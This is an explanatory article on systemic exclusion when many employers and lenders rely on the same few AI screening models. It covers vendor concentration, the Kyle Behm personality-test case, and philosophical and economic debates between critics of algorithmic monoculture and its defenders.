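# Systemic exclusion when many organisations build on the same few AI models

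## How many organisations come to judge people with the same model

Systemic exclusion occurs when one organisation after another turns a person down, shutting them out of a whole domain of opportunity, such as employment or credit. It has drawn attention since employers, lenders and other gatekeepers began to screen people with software. Many of them buy the software from the same few companies, and some of those companies build their products on the same few AI models. If ten employers rely on one model, a single mistake may lead all ten to reject an applicant, whereas a mistake by one of ten human readers need not affect the other nine applications. Researchers disagree about whether this is a distinct harm, how often it happens and what would prevent it.

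Most of the evidence comes from hiring. In July 2026, the campaign group Privacy International published *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of recruitment software. It cites an estimate that 90% of employers use some automated system to rank or screen out candidates. The estimate includes simple filters on qualifications as well as models that have learned from data.

### The path of one application

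When someone uploads a CV to a company's careers page, it usually goes to an applicant tracking system, the software that collects applications and manages them until a decision. The employer rents this software from a vendor that sells the same product to many employers. Workday, a large American vendor, runs its platform inside each customer's website. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a discrimination suit against Workday, describes one of the platform's tools, Candidate Skills Match. If the employer switches it on, the tool extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares the two lists, and shows the recruiter a grade of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" for the match.

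The two sides dispute how much the grade affects who advances. Workday told the court that customers may use its AI features, ignore them or turn them off. Derek Mobley, who sued the company, alleges that in many cases an applicant can advance only by getting past the software, and that all of his more than 100 applications to companies on the platform failed. The court let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of a group but did not decide whether the tools discriminate.

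Some screening products are themselves built on a foundation model, which a developer trains on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT models, which power ChatGPT, are examples. A vendor can adapt such a model by writing instructions for it (prompting), training a small classifier on its outputs (probing), or changing its internal weights (fine-tuning). Talenteria, one of the two recruitment platforms that Privacy International tested, advertises that it uses ChatGPT to write job descriptions and candidate emails, run a chatbot, and carry out initial screening and assessment. When an employer uses Talenteria, its judgement of an applicant may therefore depend on both Talenteria's software and OpenAI's model.

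Employers on different platforms can still share a component. Workday told the court that another of its tools, the Assessment Connector, connects to AI features made by third parties. The recruitment chatbot Paradox, a Workday company, also connects to rival tracking systems, according to Jobscan's *Applicant Tracking System (ATS) Usage Report* (2026). Employers on the same platform, meanwhile, may have switched on different tools. The table shows where sharing can occur.

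| Shared component | What the two employers have in common | What can still make their decisions differ |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Their vendors trained separate models on the same or overlapping records | Model design, later training, hiring criteria, cut-off score |
| Base model | Their vendors adapted the same foundation model | Prompts or fine-tuning, hiring criteria, cut-off score |
| Post-training data | Their vendors use different foundation models, whose developers taught them to follow instructions with similar examples and ratings | The original training data, the vendors' adaptation, hiring criteria |
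| Vendor classifier | They buy the same scoring model | Cut-off score, weight given to the score, human review |
| Whole system | They use the same model with the same criteria and the same cut-off | Nothing, until a human looks at the application |

### Monoculture, rejection and exclusion

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, gave the first formal treatment of algorithmic monoculture, which they defined narrowly as many decision-makers all relying on the same algorithm. In their model, a single vendor sells the same ranking of candidates to every firm that buys, and the other firms must rank the candidates themselves. They took the word "monoculture" from agriculture, where one pathogen can destroy a field planted with a single crop. Computer security researchers had already borrowed the comparison. Their theorem concerns the average quality of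 the people hired, but Kleinberg and Raghavan also noted the common worry that a shared algorithm could leave particular applicants "locked out of the market".

Only the bottom row of the table, and possibly the row above it, fits that definition. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened it to include similar systems, meaning those built from common parts such as training data or a foundation model. One of the paper's examples is the software American colleges use to manage enrolment. The policy researcher Alex Engler had counted between five and ten prominent vendors of this software and found their methods markedly alike. The wider definition, which covers the same or similar algorithms, is now the usual one. Polyculture is the opposite, where decision-makers use different algorithms.

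Employers that use one fixed algorithm with the same criteria and cut-off will necessarily reject the same people. If their systems share only a base model, the outcomes might overlap heavily or hardly at all. Bommasani and colleagues therefore offer only a hypothesis, that systems which share components will produce more people whom every system fails. They call this the component-sharing hypothesis, and they call the result outcome homogenization, meaning the degree to which the same people get the same outcome from different decision-makers.

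Systemic rejection occurs when every decision-maker a person applied to rejects them. How serious this is depends on how many applications they made. Someone rejected by all three employers they applied to meets the definition, but a fourth may still say yes. Systemic rejection can lead to systemic exclusion, a more serious condition in which the person is shut out of employment or credit altogether. Not every systemic rejection is a mistake. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, someone who applies for jobs as a lawyer without having passed the bar exam will rightly be rejected everywhere.

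Bias in a single employer's model is a separate problem from systemic exclusion. The model may turn away women or Black applicants at a higher rate, but they can still find work at employers that do not share the bias. There is evidence that bias varies considerably between firms. A large American study by the economist Patrick Kline and colleagues, which the 2022 paper cites, traced 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions to 21% of the firms. Conversely, a model that many employers share could repeatedly reject the same individuals while passing applicants of every race and sex at equal rates, and comparing group averages would not reveal the problem.

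### A worked example with ten employers

Suppose that ten employers each reject half of their applicants at the screening stage, and that everyone applies to all ten. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is ½ to the tenth power, which is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. This figure is the independence baseline, the rate of systemic rejection expected from the employers' individual rejection rates alone.

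If all ten employers use the same deterministic model, one that always gives the same answer to the same input, with the same criteria and cut-off, an applicant who fails one screen fails all ten, and systemic rejection rises to 50%. Among 100,000 applicants, about 98 would fail everywhere in the first case and 50,000 in the second. No employer has become stricter, and applicants still pass five of the ten screens on average, but half now pass all ten and the other half pass none.

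Partial sharing gives figures in between. If two unrelated vendors serve five employers each, a quarter of applicants fail everywhere. If one vendor serves five employers and the other five screen independently, the share is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. The share also rises with the rejection rate. Ten independent employers that each reject 90% of applicants will reject about 35% of people everywhere, so when rejection rates are high, a long run of rejections is weak evidence of a shared model.

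Real systems lie between the two extremes. The true figure is above 0.1% because employers agree to some extent even without software, since hiring managers look for similar qualities and hold some of the same prejudices. It is below 50% because vendors customise their products, employers set their own criteria, and recruiters can overrule a score. The software can also be inconsistent. When Privacy International submitted identical CVs to ten identical job listings, the scores varied on both platforms it tested. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to mean an interview for one application and a rejection for another. This inconsistency is unfair in its own way, but it gives a borderline applicant some chance of passing at the next employer.

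The example counts people who get past a screen. How many of them get jobs also depends on how many jobs there are, which is one of the main points in dispute between critics and defenders of monoculture.

### How concentrated the supply is

Hirevue, which sells video interviews and assessments, is the vendor that researchers cite most often. In 2021 the company reported 700 customers, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at over 60% as of May 2023. Hirevue's own more recent figures conflict. Its press release of 18 June (Hirevue, 2026) gives over 1,150 customers and over 60% of the Fortune 100, while its customer page gives 40%. The two percentages may differ because they are from different dates or because they define customers differently. Neither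 separates employers that let Hirevue's software score candidates from those that use it only to record or schedule interviews.

Applicant tracking systems are easier to count from outside because they leave traces on careers pages. Jobscan, which sells CV tools to job seekers, examined the careers pages of all Fortune 500 companies in June 2026 and found Workday at over 40% of them, with SAP's SuccessFactors second at 12%. Workday's lead was much smaller in a count reported by Maurer (2019), which put it at 22.6% of the Fortune 500 employers whose systems could be identified and Oracle's Taleo at 22.4%. People who apply outside the largest companies face a less concentrated market. Across 13,130 companies whose job advertisements Jobscan's users had scanned since 2016, Greenhouse had 19.0%, Workday 17.5%, Lever 15.6% and iCIMS 14.4%.

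These are shares of tracking software, and a company can run Workday with every AI feature off. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) quotes Workday's statement to the court in the Mobley litigation that "1.1 billion applications were rejected" using its software in the period at issue. That figure shows how much of the labour market passes through one vendor's platform, but not how many of the rejections were influenced by an algorithm. Companies that share a vendor also do not always share a model. The hiring vendor pymetrics trained models for individual clients' positions, although the 2026 study found 42 of its models in use at more than one company.

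Finance has better official statistics. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of firms, found that a third of AI uses came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022. The three largest model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, and the three largest cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers named. Foundation models made up 17% of AI uses. The survey covers everything that financial firms do with AI, so these shares could be higher or lower for lending decisions.

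There is no public count of how many hiring tools run on each foundation model, so there is no reliable figure for the fraction of applicants screened by the same model more than once. Even testing a product directly may not reveal which models it uses. Privacy International tested Talenteria but could not establish whether it ran entirely on ChatGPT or partly on a model of its own.

### Kyle Behm's applications

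The best-known account of one person being rejected repeatedly predates all of these models. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who founded an algorithm-auditing company, told it in her book *Weapons of Math Destruction* and in a Bloomberg column, *Personality Tests Are Failing American Workers* (2018). In 2012 Kyle Behm, a college student, applied for work at a Kroger supermarket and failed a personality test supplied by the software company Kronos. Most applicants would have heard nothing more, but a friend at Kroger told Behm the result. He recognised some of the questions from a mental health assessment he had taken during treatment for bipolar disorder. His father Roland, a lawyer, had him apply to six more companies that, according to O'Neil, used the same test, and he failed it each time. Roland Behm filed complaints against all seven companies under the Americans with Disabilities Act,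 which prohibits health exams as part of hiring.

O'Neil explained in an interview for 99% Invisible's *The Age of the Algorithm* that test companies sell the same tests "to all the businesses that will buy them", and that the buyers do not check whether their use of the tests is legal or fair. The story has since become a standard illustration of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells it as a case in which every firm Behm applied to used the same hiring algorithm.

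Reporting from the time supports a weaker version of O'Neil's account. The Wall Street Journal article *Are workplace personality tests fair?*, by Lauren Weber and Elizabeth Dwoskin, names the seven employers as Finish Line, Home Depot, Kroger, Lowe's, PetSmart, Walgreen and Yum Brands. It traces only the Kroger and PetSmart tests to a common source, the vendor Unicru, which Kronos had bought in 2006, and it names no vendor for the other five. Employers could also have the scoring customised, so two employers using the same questionnaire may have had different pass marks. Behm's rejection by all seven employers is well documented, but the claim that a single algorithm caused all of it rests on O'Neil's account.

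Some of the employers changed their practice. Kroger's test had about 80 personality questions in 2012 and later had 12. Lowe's changed its online application so that people with mental health disabilities "can more readily be considered".

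## The view that shared models wrongly shut people out

Kyle Behm's father could complain under disability law because the test resembled a mental health assessment. If the test had instead marked Behm down for some harmless oddity in his answers, he would have had no legal remedy, even if all seven employers had rejected him for it. Critics of algorithmic monoculture hold that he would still have been wronged. Most of their case comes from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and her co-authors. She and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made the basic argument in "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022), and later work supports premises that they left undefended.

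### One arbitrary employer

Creel and Hellman first concede that an arbitrary decision by one employer wrongs no one, although people often object to algorithmic decisions because they are arbitrary. They imagine a manager who interviews only applicants wearing purple shoelaces. The manager is foolish and good applicants lose out, but it is hard to say what duty to them the manager has broken.

Whether applicants can object to a decision as arbitrary depends on what "arbitrary" means. If it means unpredictable, they may have a complaint when an employer advertises one set of criteria and uses another, but the wrong is then a broken promise. If it means unconstrained by rules, the word does not fit an algorithm, which consists of rules. Creel and Hellman conclude that the complaint makes most sense as a claim that the method serves the employer's own goals badly. A single mistake does not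 prove that, since every method makes mistakes. The applicant would have to show that, on the available evidence, another method would do better across the whole pool of applicants.

Even with such proof, the applicant would be making the odd claim that the employer owes it to her to do what is good for the employer. Creel and Hellman accept that employers should consider other people's interests, but they find no duty to others to pursue one's own profit efficiently. Appealing to the principle of treating like cases alike does not help either. Two people who make widgets equally well are alike for the purpose of choosing widget makers, so a rule that picks one and rejects the other serves that purpose poorly. This objection repeats the complaint that the employer has chosen its method badly.

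Arbitrariness does not explain why rejecting someone because of their race wrongs them, since racial discrimination can serve an employer's goals quite well and still be wrong.

### The same rule across a sector

Machine-learning models acquire arbitrary rules through overfitting, which means learning accidental patterns in the training data that do not hold elsewhere. Creel and Hellman cite a system that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans but had learned to spot the word PORTABLE, which ambulance scanners stamped on their images. Patients with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance. For hiring, Creel and Hellman imagine training data in which the few graduates of Williams College all happen to have terrible ratings as employees. A model trained on that data would mark down every later applicant from Williams.

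If one employer uses that model, the Williams graduate loses one job, much as she might have lost it to the manager who liked purple shoelaces. If most employers use it, she loses access to most of the labour market. The argument from there has four steps:

1. Exclusion from a whole domain such as employment or credit does serious damage to a person's life.
2. An arrangement that does such damage needs a justification.
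3. An arbitrary rule cannot provide one, because it does not serve even the employers who use it.
4. The arrangement therefore wrongs the person it excludes, although the same rule in the hands of one employer would not.

The second step has a precedent in discrimination law, where an employer whose test disadvantages a protected group may have to show that the business needs it. Creel and Hellman extend this requirement to a screen that shuts an individual out of a domain. The justification must be stronger when the screen closes more of the domain or the domain is more important. An accurate model has some justification because it helps the employer, but Creel and Hellman add that this may not be enough if the exclusion is severe enough.

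The argument depends mostly on its first step, which they do not argue for. They note that many moral theories would accept it, each for its own reasons, and that a full defence would need an article or a book.

The conclusion also leaves open who committed the wrong. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that homogeneous outcomes may not be attributable to any single organisation, and that one organisation acting alone cannot always correct them. Creel and Hellman accordingly propose changing the arrangement, for instance by breaking up dominant vendors, instead of trying to find and correct each mistake.

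### What the excluded could reasonably reject

Creel has since based the argument on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. On this theory, roughly, an arrangement is wrong if someone living under it could reasonably reject the principles that permit it, given the burdens that the alternatives would place on other people. Her manuscript, "Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion", is unpublished, but Hedden and Raghavan summarise it in their reply to the critics. On their account, Creel holds that people whom monoculture systemically excludes could reasonably reject it if a feasible alternative that imposes little burden would reduce such exclusion. The alternative must not simply shift the exclusion to other people, who could then make the same complaint.

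Contractualism suits this purpose because it compares individuals' complaints one at a time. Thousands of employers and applicants may each gain a little from a quick, consistent screen. Under a theory that adds up benefits, those small gains could outweigh the exclusion of a few people, but Scanlon's contractualism does not allow them to be added up to outweigh one person's heavy burden.

How much employers would lose by avoiding systemic exclusion depends partly on how the models behave. Creel and Hellman describe a pool of 1,000 applicants, ten of them qualified. One model picks nine of the ten and misses Juan. A second, equally accurate model misses Alice instead. If every employer adopts the first model, Juan is shut out, even though the second would have served the employers equally well. They could choose between the two at random for each decision without losing accuracy.

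Juan has a strong complaint in this example because the alternative burdens no one. His complaint is weaker if the shared model is clearly better than its rivals, since giving it up would then place a real burden on employers and on the applicants it judges correctly. On the contractualist argument, monoculture is therefore wrong only where diversity would burden others little, and judging the size of that burden requires evidence about particular models.

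### Equality as a relation between people

In their 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues explain the harm through relational egalitarianism, the view that a just society is one whose members relate to each other as equals. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson began her argument for this view in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) by attacking fellow egalitarians who had reduced equality to a pattern of distribution, such as a division of resources that leaves nobody envying anyone else. She also listed what people need to take part in the economy as equals, including access to education, freedom to choose their occupation, fair value for their labour and recognition of what they contribute.

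Bommasani and colleagues accept that a company may rank its applicants and that companies in the same sector will often rank them similarly. They object when one ranking dominates a whole sector or territory, so that some people never work at all. Those people cannot choose an occupation or make a contribution that others could recognise. The ranking becomes a social hierarchy, and the people at the bottom struggle to deal with their fellow citizens as equals.

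The harm therefore has a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who linked autonomy to having enough varied options. They hold that a person suffers this kind of harm by losing every job or loan, but not by losing just one. They allow in a footnote that losing most opportunities might be enough in some contexts. The relational argument is therefore hard for a critic to use, because ten rejections from clients of the same vendor do not meet the threshold if the eleventh employer uses something else.

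The argument is also weaker when the people shut out don't form a recognisable group. A hierarchy of esteem requires people to be able to tell who ranks where, as they can with race or caste. If a few hundred applicants scattered across a country are each rejected because of a different quirk, nobody may ever recognise them as a group, including the applicants themselves. They do lose occupational choice, but it is harder to argue that they are at the bottom of a social hierarchy.

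### A narrow place in the structure of opportunity

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, including Creel, 2023) starts from how opportunities are arranged in a society. It takes its framework from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who uses the term "bottleneck" for any narrow place people must pass through to reach a range of opportunities. University entrance exams and CV screens are examples.

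Fishkin starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. In a society of warriors and non-warriors, the warriors have all the wealth and esteem, and a contest at the age of sixteen decides who joins them. The contest rewards only relevant skills, but warriors' children eat better and train harder, so they usually win. Suppose the society fixes this by sending every child to the same military academy from birth. The contest is now as fair as it can be, but a child with a gift for scholarship or craftsmanship still has no way to gain wealth or esteem, and neither does a potential warrior whose strengths the contest fails to measure. In Brookings' *From bottlenecks to opportunity pluralism*, Fishkin recommends that people faced with such a test ask "Why does so much depend on that one test?" as well as whether it is fair.

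Jain and colleagues judge a bottleneck by its severity and its legitimacy. Severity depends on pervasiveness, or how many people and opportunities the bottleneck affects, and strictness, or whether failing is an absolute bar or only a disadvantage. A shared hiring model is strict if failing it means rejection, and it becomes more pervasive with every employer that adopts it. Legitimacy is how well the bottleneck is justified, including how accurate it is. Following Fishkin, they give severity priority, so a severe bottleneck calls for intervention even if it is legitimate. This goes further than Creel and Hellman, who accept that a good enough reason could in principle justify the exclusion.

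Jain and colleagues value variety in models, criteria and decision-makers only as a means of opening opportunities to different people, so they do not object to the use of one algorithm as such. They describe a society in which a single algorithm controls access to every opportunity but gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. They count this society as pluralistic in the way that matters, because nearly everyone has several chances to reach things they value. By the same reasoning, twenty vendors with twenty different models would be no improvement if all twenty rejected the same people.

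### Equal treatment of groups, and accuracy

None of these arguments requires the people excluded to share a race or sex, so they apply even to a model that passes every usual test of fairness between groups. Creel and Hellman say they are concerned even when only one person is persistently misclassified, and they call such a person an "algorithmic Job" after the biblical figure. In the abstract for her talk at MIT's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), Creel asked whether such exclusion is unfair and, if so, whether the unfairness depends on a correlation with bias. In her manuscript, she argues that the harms of monoculture cannot be reduced to discrimination.

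The reason is that discrimination is a wrong that depends on how people are treated compared with others, whereas the critics object to what happens to a person's life. An essay published by the American Social Science Research Council illustrates the difference with workers who are denied access to the bathroom at work, and who would hardly be satisfied if their bosses were denied it too. Discrimination can still compound the harm of exclusion. If the people a shared model shuts out are mostly Black or mostly women, Creel and Hellman regard that as a further wrong that needs its own justification.

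Models can be accurate on average and still wrongly shut some people out everywhere, because average accuracy doesn't show whether the same people bear the mistakes each time. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 2% of qualified applicants, and 100,000 qualified people apply to all ten. If the mistakes are independent, practically nobody is rejected by all ten, but if the employers share one model, the same 2,000 people are. Each employer is 98% accurate on these applicants in both cases, and none could detect the difference from its own records. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2022 that homogeneous outcomes deserve attention even, and perhaps especially, when models are highly accurate, since it is then easy to neglect the few people whom every model fails.

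An accurate model, however, is not arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense, so the employer has a reason to use it. The critics then have to show that the harm to the people it excludes outweighs that reason, or that an equally accurate alternative would spread the mistakes across more people.

### A quirk and a missing licence

Consider two people whom every employer has rejected. One is the Williams graduate, qualified for the work but marked down for her college. The other has applied only for jobs as a lawyer and has never passed the bar exam. A count of systemic rejections would treat them identically. The four arguments do not:

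| Argument | Rejected through a quirk of the model | Rejected for lacking a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Creel and Hellman | The rule helps nobody, so nothing justifies the exclusion | The rule protects clients and closes only one profession |
| Contractualism | She can reject the arrangement if a cheap alternative exists | Clients could reject the alternative, which would expose them to unqualified lawyers |
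| Relational equality | She loses her choice of occupation | She can enter other occupations, and this one too if she has access to the training |
| Bottleneck theory | The screen is strict and pervasive | The requirement is strict but covers one profession |

The licence case is easy partly because the rule is public. An applicant without a licence knows why she was rejected and what to do about it. The Williams graduate would probably never learn the reason, and could not change her college if she did. The verdict also depends on how many jobs require a licence. If most did, and only wealthy families could afford the training, the relational and bottleneck arguments would count against the requirement however well it predicted performance.

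People with criminal convictions are a harder case. A court has found them responsible for what they did, and an employer may believe, sometimes correctly, that a conviction predicts trouble at work. A rule against hiring them is therefore not simply arbitrary, but they also can't satisfy it by obtaining a published qualification. Fishkin's *The Anti-Bottleneck Principle* (2014) argues that shutting them out of all work is bad for society whatever they deserve, and that the law should loosen the bottleneck. Creel and Hellman's argument is less definite, because it depends on whether the employer's reason is strong enough to justify exclusion on that scale. The critics therefore agree about arbitrary exclusion but may disagree about exclusion that has some basis in fact.

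### What counts as a chance

Creel's argument concerns screening, the stage at which software decides which applications a person will read. According to Stanford's *Outgoing Postdoc Spotlight*, a profile of Creel, companies that screen CVs with machine learning typically eliminate 90 to 95% of them before any human looks. In her manuscript, as Hedden and Raghavan report it, Creel defines a chance at a job as a score that guarantees human consideration, so by her definition anyone the software screens out has had no chance.

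Hedden and Raghavan call this a mistake and compare hiring to a sports league with a regular season followed by playoffs. A team that misses the playoffs can no longer win the championship, but it did have a chance when the season began. Likewise, they argue, an applicant has a chance until the software rejects her. They add that this is clearest if chances are epistemic, meaning that they reflect what people know. Nobody knows in advance whom the model will reject, so everyone starts with some chance. They concede that passing a screen can bring confidence or interview practice, but otherwise see little value in it for someone who does not get the job. They conclude that the debate should be about who gets hired.

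The comparison defeats the definition as stated, but Creel could give up the definition and keep her conclusion. Her best reply is that a shared model can reduce the number of chances an applicant gets. Losing one game in a sports season does not settle the next, but under a shared model the first application may settle the second. The hiring vendor pymetrics, which Bommasani and colleagues studied in 2026, scored applicants on how they played a set of online games and reused the results for any further application within 330 days. Two employers with the same pymetrics model would therefore have received the same score for the same person. Bommasani and colleagues point out that someone who applies to two employers can reasonably expect two evaluations and so two chances. Few applicants in the pymetrics data met the same model at different employers, so this reply identifies a wrong without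 showing that it is common.

The appeal to epistemic chances is weaker than the sports comparison. Someone who buys a lottery ticket that the organisers never put in the drum has an epistemic chance of winning until she learns what happened. She still has good reason to complain, because she was promised a place in the draw and did not get one. Applicants who don't know whether a fixed model will reject them have only this kind of chance.

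Creel can also defend the value of human consideration without treating it as a good in itself. *The Anti-Bottleneck Principle* points out that employers judge merit more roughly in the first cut than in the final choice, and so discard some people they would have hired after a full review. Getting past the screen therefore affects who gets the job, which is the outcome Hedden and Raghavan care about. This argument has a drawback for Creel, however, because it makes human consideration valuable mainly as a route to a job. It also does not apply in the setting that Hedden and Raghavan prefer to analyse, where software ranks everyone and no human review follows.

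Hedden and Raghavan also consider a version of the objection based on the philosopher John Broome's view of fairness. Broome holds that when several people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. A fixed shared model gives each applicant a chance of either zero or one, which looks unfair by this standard. Hedden and Raghavan answer that applicants differ in merit and so do not have equal claims. Broome would still give people with unequal claims chances in proportion to those claims. Hedden and Raghavan find this far from obvious, and they show that even this principle would not always count against a shared model. If two applicants deserve chances of 0.9 and 0.1, a system that gives them 1 and 0 comes closer to fairness than one that gives them 0.5 each.

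That arithmetic is an argument against flipping a coin between a strong applicant and a weak one, but it does not apply to Alice and Juan, who are both qualified and whom two equally accurate models rank differently. Their claims are equal as far as any employer can tell, so Broome's principle applies in its basic form, and a shared model that always rejects Juan violates it. If the employers have only nine places to fill, giving Juan a chance reduces Alice's.

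## The view that shared models exclude no more people than different ones

If employers have nine places for ten qualified applicants, at least one of them will go without a job, however many algorithms the employers use. Hedden and Raghavan defend monoculture on this basis. They argue that employers have a roughly fixed number of jobs and each person can take only one, so sharing an algorithm may change who goes without a job but not how many people do. They conclude that the arguments made so far about exclusion give no reason to prefer polyculture.

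### A fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan dispute the critics' claim that an applicant whom one employer's algorithm rejects will fail at every other employer that uses it. They argue that the later employers are choosing from a different pool. In their model, employers hire in turn, each taking its top-ranked candidate from those still available. If they share a ranking, the first employer hires the top candidate and rejects the runner-up, whom the second employer then hires. Hedden and Raghavan study the extreme case, in which one ranking settles every decision, because if that is fairly harmless, milder forms of sharing probably are too.

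They credit the general result to Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023). In that model, applicants outnumber places, and firms see only an estimate of each applicant's true value, with some random error. Under monoculture all firms share one estimate, and under polyculture each firm makes its own. Each firm makes an offer to every applicant whose estimate is above its cutoff, applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cutoffs settle at the level that exactly fills the places.

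Suppose 1,000 people apply to two equally popular employers with 250 places each. If the employers share a score, both set their cutoff at the median. The top 500 applicants each get two offers, take the one they prefer, and fill every place. If the two employers' scores are unrelated, cutoffs at the median would give 750 people at least one offer, which is more than the employers can take. Each employer therefore has to raise its cutoff until it makes offers to only the top 29% of its own ranking. Then 500 people have an offer and 500 have none, the same as with a shared score.

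The same adjustment applies to the earlier example of ten employers, in which independent decisions left only about 0.1% of people rejected everywhere. If there are jobs for only half of the applicants, ten independent employers cannot each accept half. Each has to reject about 93%, and half of the applicants are again rejected everywhere.

People who do get jobs are better off under the shared score. In the two-employer example, all 500 successful applicants get their first choice, compared with 293 when the scores are unrelated. Peng and Garg prove a general version of this. Hedden and Raghavan add that applicants with several offers may be able to bargain for higher pay, although most research on this concerns people who already have a job.

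Hedden and Raghavan also give a small example in which candidates A, B and C apply to two firms, and Firm 1 hires first. An algorithm can rank the three candidates in six ways. If the firms share an algorithm, C gets no job when it ranks C last, which happens in two of the six rankings. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C gets no job in 12 of them: six in which Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 prefers B to C, and six in which Firm 1 hires B and Firm 2 prefers A to C. C's risk is therefore one third in both cases.

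The count assumes that every ranking is equally likely, as it would be if the algorithms had no information about the candidates. When the algorithms do have information, the number of jobless people stays the same, but people's risks of being jobless change. Peng and Garg find that monoculture is more likely than polyculture to leave out people whom firms with perfect information would have hired. This finding is the starting point for the view that the main harm of monoculture is lost information. They add that their results do not address the worry that monoculture could spread racial or socioeconomic bias.

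The fixed number of jobs is a particular problem for Creel's contractualist argument, which requires an alternative that doesn't simply move the exclusion onto other people. If no choice of algorithms can reduce the number of jobless people, no alternative meets that requirement. A critic could still argue that polyculture distributes exclusion more fairly, or deny that the number of jobs is fixed.

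### Exclusion of a whole group

A shared algorithm might leave no more people jobless than different algorithms would, but those people might all be of one race or sex. Hedden and Raghavan imagine 100 candidates and 90 firms that hire one person each. Under monoculture, every member of a group goes jobless only if the shared algorithm ranks them all in the bottom ten. Under polyculture, someone can go jobless without being near the bottom of any ranking. For example, a candidate whom all 90 algorithms rank second will get no job if each algorithm ranks a different candidate first. So a whole group can be excluded without all 90 algorithms ranking its members in the bottom ten, which would be far less likely than one biased algorithm doing so.

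Which system is riskier therefore depends on what is known about the algorithms. If nothing is known and every ranking is equally likely, the risk is the same. If every available algorithm is biased enough to put some group at the very bottom, monoculture is certain to shut a group out, while polyculture may not. If no algorithm is that biased, monoculture cannot shut a group out, while polyculture still could by accident. Hedden and Raghavan do not think any of these assumptions is obviously the most realistic. They also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one ranking produces all the outcomes, though this would help only if someone with the power to correct it could examine the ranking.

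Their test is very strict, because it counts a group as excluded only when every member is jobless. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance that a particular group of ten makes up the entire jobless group is about 1 in 17 trillion under either system. Discrimination usually shows up as a difference in rates, which can arise even when no ranking is biased.

Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025), in *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets*, study what happens when decision-makers agree more about one group's members than about another's. They confirm that the total number of people without a place stays constant. But the group they agree about more gets fewer of the places, even if every decision-maker spreads both groups evenly through its ranking.

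The example with 1,000 applicants shows why. Suppose half of them belong to a group whose members get the same score from both employers, and the other half to a group whose two scores are unrelated. The places fill when each employer makes offers to the top 38% of each group. In the first group, everyone who misses one cutoff misses both, so 309 of the 500 get no offer. Members of the second group who miss one cutoff have what Castera and colleagues call an "independent second chance" at the other employer, so only 191 get no offer. Anyone who checked either employer alone would see the same offer rate for both groups.

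Castera and colleagues suggest that such a gap could arise if an algorithm has more informative data about one population than another, or if one group is more likely to take a standardised test that every college uses. They prove the result for two colleges and, under symmetry conditions, for more, but they do not measure it in a real labour market. A shared algorithm that raises agreement equally for everyone would not produce the gap, so Hedden and Raghavan are right that monoculture does not always harm a group. But their reply does not rule out a large harm to a group even if some of its members still find work.

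### Chances of zero and one

Hedden and Raghavan answer the objection based on Broome's theory of fairness by denying that applicants have equal claims. They also question whether only monoculture gives applicants a zero or one chance of being hired. A shared algorithm can be partly random, since firms often experiment with software that is already in use, and it can adjust an applicant's score to suit each firm. Under polyculture, if every algorithm is fixed and everyone knows the order in which the firms will hire, each applicant's chance is also zero or one.

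The hiring order brings chance into their version of polyculture. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B. If Firm 1 goes first, it hires A, Firm 2 hires C, and B goes jobless. If Firm 2 goes first, C goes jobless instead. Under a shared ranking, the order doesn't affect who gets a job.

They add that a system can share a feature with an ideal system and still be worse than one that lacks it. A perfectly just society might have no soup kitchens, but that is no reason to close the ones that exist. They apply this principle when they compare a shared ranking with a coin toss between a strong applicant and a weak one. The comparison favours monoculture only if the shared ranking puts the stronger applicant first. If a quirk reverses the order, the stronger applicant has no chance, and the coin toss is much fairer.

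### The same people year after year

Two systems could leave equal numbers of people jobless each year while one of them left out the same people every time. Hedden and Raghavan test this with a simple model in which every job lasts a year and then everyone applies again. A shared ranking that never changes leaves the same people jobless each year. Different algorithms that never change do too, unless the hiring order varies. In the market with three candidates, the order matters only if both algorithms rank the same candidate first and different candidates second, as in 6 of the 36 pairs. Varying the hiring order therefore does little to spread joblessness around, at least in a market this small.

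Their main reply is that any decent algorithm changes its rankings as people gain credentials and experience. Under monoculture, a change in who is at the bottom of the ranking always changes who goes jobless, but under polyculture it may not. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, then A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, A and C get the jobs again and B is still out of work.

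They also argue that polyculture could be the more rigid system. If many different algorithms together identify the best candidates more accurately, the results should vary less from year to year, and the weakest candidates would go jobless every time. This may be true, but it does not fully answer the critics, who object more to shutting out a qualified person because of an algorithm's quirk than to repeatedly passing over someone who would do the job badly.

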